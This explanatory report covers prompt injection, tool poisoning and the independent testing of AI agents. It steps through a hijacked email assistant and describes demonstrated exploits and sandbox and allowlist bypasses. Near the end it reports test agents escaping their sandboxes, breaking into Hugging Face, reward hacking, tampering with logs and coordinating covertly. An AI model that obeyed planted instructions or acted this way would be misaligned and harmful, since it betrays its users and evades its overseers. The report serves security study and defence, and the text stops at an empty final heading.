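# Prompt injection, tool misuse and the independent testing of AI agents

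## How an AI agent acts, and why what it reads can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses tool calls, reads the results and continues until a task is done. A tool call is a structured request, such as to send an email or run a command, that ordinary software carries out. People use agents to handle mail, write code, browse the web and make payments. In each of these tasks the agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of it may come from an attacker. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put it first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, as it had in both earlier editions of its list. Recorded incidents are still relatively few, according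 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Agents can also do damage with their tools when no attacker is involved. Companies and public bodies test agents for both problems, often by attacking them on purpose. Some of the firms that make the tests now belong to model developers, the companies that train and sell the models that agents run on, so it matters who ran a test as well as what the results were.

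### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the computer in use, and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model produces further tokens one at a time. These tokens form either a final answer or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model calls a shell tool with a command that prints the contents of a file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to everything that came before, and sends it all back to the model, which produces another tool call or an answer. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

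The model's context is everything it reads before its next step. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so text that enters the context at step three is still there at step thirty, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

The model only produces text. The harness, which holds the passwords and permissions, acts on that text, for example by opening a file or a mailbox. Any hard limit on an agent's actions therefore has to be set in ordinary software, and it may cover some tools but not others. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, but does not confine tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

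### An email assistant and a stranger's message

Suppose an office manager uses an email assistant with tools for reading mail, searching the company's files and sending mail. She asks it to go through the morning's messages and summarise any that need a reply. One message comes from a stranger. Most of it reads like a routine business enquiry, but the sender wrote one paragraph for the assistant, claiming that the manager has already approved forwarding a supplier contract to an outside address.

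1. The harness builds the first context from the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the manager's request.
2. The model emits a call to read the inbox. The harness fetches the new messages and appends them all, the stranger's included.
3. The context now holds the manager's request for a summary and the stranger's request for a contract. If the model gives the stranger's words the weight of a user's, its next output is a call to search the files for the contract.
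4. The assistant has permission to search files, so the harness runs the search and appends the contract.
5. The model emits a call to send mail, with the contract attached and the stranger's address as the recipient. The mail server accepts it, because the login is the manager's own.
6. The model writes the summary. Nothing guarantees that the summary will mention the message it has just sent.

From the third step on, the agent is hijacked, meaning that it is carrying out an attacker's instructions. No software has malfunctioned. The manager might have wanted any one of these calls on another day, and each would appear well formed in a log. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as a general property of attacks on agents, where the harm comes from a combination of individually authorised actions.

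The third step is conditional because the same context can produce different outputs on different runs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. In testing it worked half the time, though the user's request favoured the attacker by telling the agent to read every source in the day's mail that bore on new employees. Criminals evidently still think the method is worth trying, as Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing messages aimed at both human readers and AI assistants.

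### Why the context does not settle who has authority

Model developers try to mark where text comes from. Every item in a Codex prompt has a role, and the roles rank in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents generally have a further role for tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this output as content to be incorporated "but never obeyed". In principle, the agent should therefore not follow instructions in the stranger's paragraph in the email example, because the paragraph arrives as tool output.

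The role markers are tokens in the sequence, like the text they label. Training makes a model tend to weigh text according to its marker, but no separate mechanism stops text under a low-ranking marker from steering the output.

Ye and colleagues measured how weak the tendency can be. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The writing style produced the same internal signal as the correct marker, and it overrode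 a marker that contradicted it.

That demonstration used one conversation and one fairly small model, though the researchers found a similar pattern in others. There is more evidence for the link to attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. In a separate experiment, the researchers took injections that imitated the model's reasoning and reworded them to remove the imitation but keep the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style caused the effect.

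An attacker can also imitate the role markers, because tool output enters the same stream of tokens as the genuine ones. Many models reserve special tokens for these markers, and serving software may convert an imitation inside an email into the real reserved token. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had the software encode such imitations as ordinary text, and the share of successful attacks fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open-weight models. On the fourth, the difference was only 8 points, because the model still treated the forged turn as genuine based on its wording. In 33 of the 67 distinct configurations the researchers examined, the usual setting for this fix did not cover the markers that surround tool output.

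Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed markers when a genuine marker was set against a misleading style. Zhan and colleagues found that markers accounted for most of an attack's effect when the attacker's text could acquire something close to a genuine marker. These findings are compatible because the papers tested different situations. In both, the model has learned to treat authority as a matter of degree, and an outsider's text can gain more of it.

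### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds and fails

The name "prompt injection" comes from an older flaw called SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor fills in the username box with characters that end the name and begin a new command, the database executes that command.

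In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, given a text to translate, would follow an instruction contained in the text instead. A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the flaw. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and other people's words into one string, which is the SQL mistake over again. (The security company Preamble had reported the problem privately to OpenAI that May as "command injection", according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*.)

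The comparison with SQL injection correctly describes the cause of prompt injection, but SQL injection has a dependable remedy. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, and the database never interprets the username as a command, whatever characters it contains. Willison at first hoped for a language-model interface that separated instructions from data in the same way, but a reader told him that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two and that injections in the data field still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought an equivalent of parameterised queries would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible,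 to build on the existing language-model architecture.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned engineers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a database handles commands and data by different rules, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters for known bad phrases do not solve this problem, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. David C worries that a team that thinks it faces another SQL injection will expect a complete fix and design its product accordingly. OpenAI also wrote that month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported.

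Better labels would not fully solve the problem. An email assistant is useful because mail influences what it does. If the manager tells it to deal with requests from suppliers, and a supplier asks for a copy of the contract, she wants the assistant to act on that email. To distinguish that request from the stranger's message, the assistant has to judge whether the sender is genuine and the claimed approval is true. OpenAI similarly says that, for software that screens incoming text, catching a well-made injection is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge.

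### Direct and indirect injection, jailbreaking and tool misuse

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could steer a system they had no access to by planting instructions in a web page or document and waiting for somebody else's application to retrieve it. Earlier discussion had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Their demonstrations worked against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools, as well as their own test applications. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and they described assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send it out, well before such assistants were common. They also noted that an assistant that could read and send mail could pass an injection on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

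Writers use several neighbouring terms loosely. The table gives the sense each has here.

| Term | Meaning | With the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker types unauthorised instructions straight into the model's input | A temporary worker types a message that makes the assistant reveal its developer's hidden instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | The attacker places the instructions in outside content that the agent reads | The stranger's message about the contract |
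| Jailbreaking | A user gets the model to break its developer's safety rules | The manager talks the assistant into writing a scam letter |
| Tool misuse | The agent makes harmful or unauthorised use of a tool it legitimately holds, with or without an attacker | The manager asks it to send the contract to Maria, and it picks the wrong Maria |

Sources disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, insists that jailbreaking is a separate issue, because developers who confuse the two conclude that the worst outcome is a model embarrassing its maker, and ignore a flaw that exposes their own customers. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection.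 Two test reports can therefore both give a figure for "prompt injection" but have measured different things.

Tool misuse overlaps with the injection terms because it describes what the agent did, whereas they describe what caused it. In its first list of risks for agents, OWASP (2025) listed tool misuse separately from the hijacking of an agent's behaviour. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes tool misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs, and only poisoned inputs need an attacker. The forwarded contract belongs under both tool misuse and hijacking.

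### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The assistant is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone else. Security engineers used the term long before language models. Hardy describes the original case in *The Confused Deputy*. In the 1970s, a company that rented out computer time had a compiler that customers ran to translate their code. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put some debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

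Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. The email assistant is in a similar position. It has the manager's access to files and mail but acts on text from both the manager and strangers, and the mail server checks only the login. Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The customer could then hand over only permissions the customer already had. David C doubts that anything equivalent will work inside a language model and calls such models "inherently confusable". On that view, an agent's designer should plan for the damage an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

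Willison's "lethal trifecta" makes the same question easy to apply to data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three: the contract, the stranger's message and the send-mail tool. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, but outward channels are easy to overlook. A tool that can load an image from a web address, or offer the user a link to click, can send stolen data out. Willison had by then collected dozens of examples from commercial products, and the vendors had usually responded by closing the outward channel. Users who assemble their own tools through MCP have no vendor to do that for them.

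The trifecta tests only for data theft. An assistant with no outward channel could still delete the contract on a stranger's instructions. OpenAI uses a broader framework from conventional security analysis, in which an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Deleting files and making payments are both sinks.

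### Measuring the risk, and who does the measuring

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated rules. The rate depends heavily on those rules, as experiments by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, encounters a planted instruction along the way, and counts as hijacked if it completes the planted task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red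 teamers at the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack succeeded against the same model 81% of the time.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Across five planted tasks, the average was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks must have kept failing however often the testers repeated them. The average also combines tasks of very different severity. One was to send a harmless email to an unknown recipient, while another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The model is now two years old and these percentages do not describe current agents, but interpreting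 a figure for a current agent also requires knowing who designed the attacks and for which system, how many attempts they made, and what counted as success.

Independent assurance is evidence about a system's security from a party that does not gain from a favourable result. OpenAI said in its 2026 post that, in most cases it knows of, attempts to make ChatGPT pass secrets to a third party fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. That may well be right, and OpenAI can see attacks on ChatGPT that outsiders cannot. But OpenAI sells the product, and its post includes no count of attempts or rules for scoring them. CAISI had no product to sell when it published the 81% figure. A company's test of its own model would not be independent even if it used the same method. Anthropic could run AgentDojo on its own model with the same attacks and scoring and get an accurate figure, but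 that figure would still come from a company that gains from a favourable result.

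## Attacks on agents in use

CAISI measured its success rates in a simulated office and a simulated bank. The evidence about agents in everyday use is patchier. Most of it comes from demonstrations, in which researchers attack a commercial product under controlled conditions and report the flaw to the vendor. There is also a growing record of attempts, in which someone leaves instructions where an agent may read them, but there is usually no sign of whether any agent obeyed. Few attacks have led to a proven loss. The largest was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, in which the thieves used an AI tool for one step among many.

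### Email and documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their company's mail and documents, so anyone who can email an employee can give it text to read. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a resulting flaw that came to light in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot search the recipient's inbox for sensitive information and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The data was sent only if the recipient clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

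EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security discovered in the same product, required no click. The attacker controlled only an email. Copilot had permission to read content from across the organisation, and its output could trigger requests to outside servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the flaw to combining these capabilities with a model that followed instructions in retrieved text. In the researchers' controlled test, Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe.

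Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, in its own hosted service and reported no known exploitation of customers. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, though both described a leak that required no privileges and no action by the victim. These scores rate how bad an attack could be, not how often attacks have happened. The subtitle of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first real-world exploit of its type, though researchers are the only people known to have used it against the real product.

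A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, add it to a web address and visit that address. The agent visited the address from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of staff computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats this case, too, as a demonstration and cites no campaign against real users.

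Each of these attacks needed all three parts of the lethal trifecta. *Trust No AI* records that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, so that data could not leak through them. This protects the data but doesn't make the model better at recognising instructions from untrusted sources.

### Web pages

Unlike an email sent to a chosen victim, a public web page can reach any agent that visits it, so researchers can find planted instructions in large numbers without finding a victim. Google searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages with familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results. This filtering was necessary because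 most of the pages that matched were articles or teaching material about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction telling assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted to shape AI summaries, promote their business or keep agents away. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data and some that tried to delete the user's files, but these mostly looked like experiments by individuals. It saw little use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of pages behind that percentage. Its search also missed most social media and any wording outside its list of phrases.

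Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed by its own monitoring and says attackers are actively weaponising the technique. Its most elaborate example is a page selling "military glasses" at a sham discount, with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The attempts were concealed in several ways so that only one had to get past a filter. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad-checking agent.

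The two assessments probably differ because Unit 42 can seldom see whether an injection worked, so it grades the severity of each one by what its author wanted. A hidden comment telling agents to delete their database counts as critical, even though few agents that read the page will have a database they can delete. A footer on a personal website meant to extract a company's contact details also counts as critical. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of what Unit 42 detected. The largest category, at 28.6%, was injections meant only to make a model produce something irrelevant, such as a recipe for flan.

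Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closer to showing how a criminal might make money. The security company found a site posing as documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text told coding agents that they could clear an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable by card or to a cryptocurrency wallet. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam did not depend on agents. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to rank the fake site as the official one.

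Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. On four of them, two Llama models and two Gemini models, the agent paid for the fake key. The DeBank imitation fooled GPT-5.4 when the agent read it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent read it alone. It fooled none of the 26 when the agent also had the genuine site for comparison. This is evidence that the context matters as well as the model, but the test covered only one agent, which was unusually permissive.

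Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The scammers asked for about 0.0012 ether, and Zscaler found that the wallet had received larger sums, possibly from earlier schemes. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), nonetheless lists financial losses among the results. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would record a loss that the original investigation does not establish.

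Adding up different companies' findings could also count the same operator more than once. Unit 42's list of cases includes a page that tries to make agents buy running shoes. Zscaler linked that page's domain, along with other sites, to the fake Python library through an account on the code-hosting service GitHub. The two companies' reports of payment scams may therefore describe the work of one operator.

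### Tool descriptions

When a user connects a tool through MCP, whoever runs the tool's server supplies the description that appears in the agent's prompt. A malicious operator can put instructions to the model in that description, a technique known as tool poisoning.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. They connected an agent that had a legitimate WhatsApp tool to a malicious server offering a harmless "random fact of the day". The server had no access to WhatsApp, but after the user had accepted it, it changed its description to include instructions on how the agent should use the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to a number the attacker controlled, in what looked like an ordinary message.

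A user who checked the recipient and full text of the outgoing message could still catch the theft, so SmarterArticles goes a little too far in concluding that approval prompts, on which many organisations rely, become irrelevant to an attack like this. But the user had approved the fact server when it was harmless and the WhatsApp tool because it was genuine, and neither decision was careless. A better safeguard would be to ask for approval again whenever a tool's description changed.

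Researchers have since caught a malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, in the wild. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* calls it the first such case and reports that its makers released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. Like the WhatsApp demonstration, the package gained trust before abusing it, but it did not need to deceive a model because its own code stole the data.

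SmarterArticles reports that in April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed what it considered a systemic flaw at the core of the MCP standard, and that Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was intentional. Users cannot expect a patch to remove behaviour that a vendor regards as part of the design, so they have to limit what they connect.

### Code repositories and packages

Coding agents read a great deal of outside text, including bug reports, documentation and other people's code. They also have unusually powerful tools, and many can run commands on the computer where they work. Some run unattended in the automated pipelines that test and publish software whenever somebody proposes a change.

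In December 2025 Aikido Security disclosed a group of flaws in such pipelines and named them PromptPwnd. The pipelines pasted text from bug reports and proposed changes directly into an agent's prompt. Aikido's Rein Daelman demonstrated the problem on a live system, the public repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. He controlled only the text of a bug report, but the agent that read it could run commands and had access to the repository's real credentials. It leaked an API key and several access tokens. Google patched the problem within four days, according to SmarterArticles.

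Many coding agents try to limit the damage with an allowlist, a set of commands that the harness will run without asking the user. Will Vandevanter of the security company Trail of Bits showed in October 2025 that harnesses often checked a command's name but ignored its options, some of which can make a harmless command run a dangerous one. SmarterArticles describes a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-54795, which Anthropic has patched. It let an attacker get past the approval prompt by hiding a command inside one the harness permitted.

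Two later advisories show similar weaknesses in other products. In the coding tool Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the agent's working environment so that an approved command delivered malicious code (CVE-2026-22708). Help Net Security points out that the allowlist helped the attacker by approving the command automatically. In OpenAI's Codex, the model's output could redefine the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it (CVE-2025-59532). Hard limits on an agent have to be enforced by ordinary software, which has bugs. These limits failed when text from the model or an attacker could influence how the software applied them.

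Attackers can also poison the software that an agent installs or is built from. The largest recent case involved LiteLLM, a package that connects agent frameworks to language models. CrewAI, DSPy, Microsoft's GraphRAG and dozens of other frameworks depend on it. In March 2026 attackers used a compromised automated job connected with Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, to steal the credential that LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. They then published two versions of LiteLLM containing a backdoor. These versions were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times.

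The LiteLLM backdoor affected real users, but it was ordinary malicious code that ran without prompt injection. The number of victims is uncertain because automated systems may download the same package many times. Help Net Security attributes the attack to hackerbot-claw, a program that supposedly needed no human direction after its launch, but the article offers no evidence that it ran unaided. LiteLLM's users were exposed because one stolen credential was enough to publish a new version, so the defence is the same whether or not a human directed the attack.

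The two kinds of attack can be combined. Becca Lynch of NVIDIA's security testing team demonstrated an attack on Cursor with its automatic mode switched on. A proposed code change added a malicious package to a project's list of required software, and the agent installed it. SmarterArticles quotes Lynch as saying the attack worked because the agent had too many privileges and trusted data it should not have.

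### Stored memory and the July 2026 disclosures

Many agents keep notes between sessions, for example about a user's preferences or the state of a project. If an injection gets into those notes, the harness may load it into the context days after the agent read the email or web page that carried it. The agent then reads the attacker's text as its own record. Deleting the original message does not remove the injection from the notes, and a user who notices odd behaviour has little reason to connect it with something the agent read last week.

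Four research teams disclosed agent flaws, including memory poisoning, within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents these flaws as variations on one problem. In earlier research on the agents in Notion 3.0, a workplace application, the company Code Integrity warned about the combination of an agent, access to tools and long-term memory. The closest parallel in real attacks comes from the security company Check Point, which, according to SmarterArticles, reports that attackers have started planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust in every session.

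In another of the July disclosures, Manifold Security found that any extension installed in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The attack did not involve memory or an injected instruction. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, and it did not check that the click was genuine, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent would do the reading silently.

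Much like Hardy's compiler, Claude for Chrome was a confused deputy here. It used its own access on behalf of a program pretending to be the user. A model that resisted every injected instruction would still have been vulnerable, because the forged click triggered a request that users legitimately make.

### What the incident counts measure

The 2025 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* listed plausible threats. The 2026 edition instead cites catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk. The risks are therefore no longer hypothetical, although a vendor can publish an advisory about a flaw that nobody has exploited.

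Help Net Security reports that OWASP tracks 53 agent projects, of which 28 are coding agents. The projects with the most security advisories were:

| Project | Type | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Agent framework | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

These figures are a poor guide to which product is most dangerous, because a popular project that invites scrutiny and publishes its fixes will collect more advisories than one that does neither.

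According to the article's headline, prompt injection causes most security failures of agents in production. The article cites OWASP's list of agent risks, which links prompt injection to six of its ten categories. This shows that prompt injection can lead to many types of harm, but not what share of incidents it causes, because some categories may contain far more incidents than others. The review also discusses failures that involved no attacker.

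Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts the company observed, according to SmarterArticles. A detection means that Check Point identified an injection in a prompt, whether or not an agent obeyed it. The rise probably reflects some mixture of more attacks, better detection and customers giving their agents more outside text to read.

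Check Point's fivefold rise and Google's 32% rise are compatible because they cover different months and different data. Check Point's figure is for prompts on their way to models, while Google's is for pages in a web archive. Both suggest growing interest among attackers, but they don't measure how much harm resulted.

### The Binance theft

Binance published its first account of the October theft on 3 November 2026, five days after it happened. The operation began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet development team tried to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the attackers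 had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

In September, somebody posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. The engineer went through interviews with a fake company and received a coding assignment that contained malicious code. The code replaced one of the engineer's development tools with a version that took commands from the attackers.

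The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools on 20 October. What Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* suggests that the tool played a part in reaching two more engineers' computers. On 29 October the attackers drained the funds through the computer of an engineer who had fallen for neither the advertisement nor the interview. They were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports. The FBI has blamed North Korean hackers.

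Segal argues that the new element in this attack was the use of the victim's own AI. Security specialists have spent years asking what hackers could do with their own AI models, and much less time asking what hackers could do with the AI tools inside the companies they break into. He considers this the first large incident to raise the second question in public. The other steps involved a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software. Segal says these were all conventional, and told The Jerusalem Post that "none of it required a model."

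By Segal's account, the AI tool helped the attackers spread inside Binance only after they controlled an engineer's machine, and the other steps Segal lists explain the rest of the theft. The tool was a small part of the operation, but it may have been necessary, because the attackers might not have found another way to the two computers. Segal's account doesn't suggest prompt injection. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can use the employee's tools, with whatever access they have.

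The engineer in June was trying to install an AI tool, but the harm came from the advertisement and the tampered installer, and the same trick would work with any popular program. Landymore's headline therefore overstates the connection when it attributes the theft to "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests.

AI may have mattered more through its effect on Binance's permissions. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*, co-chief executive He Yi said on 28 November that the company had loosened some employees' access during its push to adopt AI this year. It is reasonable to suspect a link between that loosening and the over-broad permission on Segal's list, but EconoTimes does not connect the two.

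Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance rebuilt its systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Binance now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require, set up sandboxes on company devices and bring in three outside security firms for audits. Segal advises running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would have contained the malicious assignment in September even if the engineer suspected nothing. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report fake job interviews, since reporting one means admitting that they were looking for another job.

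## Harm done by agents without an attacker

An agent can leak data or break systems while working on the task its user set, even when nobody is trying to redirect it. It may assume a permission that nobody gave, or act on the wrong target, such as when an email assistant picks the wrong contact named Maria. If it finds no solution within its limits, it may exceed them. It may also satisfy the measure of success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

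In the best-documented cases of 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked companies and people outside the test. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers switch off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most a model could do. Because these agents had been told to attack something, the cases are a poor guide to how often an office assistant would attack outsiders.

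### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the set included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used flaws in that service to get onto the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the tasks.

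OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) added in its running disclosure that they had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

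Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about credentials in its research network on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. It had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken over the package service. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. These dates support the reading in the headline of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

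OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. The agents were using the package service as a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there during the incident were among the 198 that no model had solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the public version of ExploitGym also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

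Outside investigators broadly confirmed this account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

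Something close to indirect prompt injection also happened on the message board, with no outsider involved. One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

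In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how readily such behaviour spreads, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents were cheating on automated checks, so these figures don't predict how many would join a break-in, but they suggest that testing agents one at a time will understate what a group may do.

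### Anthropic's incidents and its change of mind

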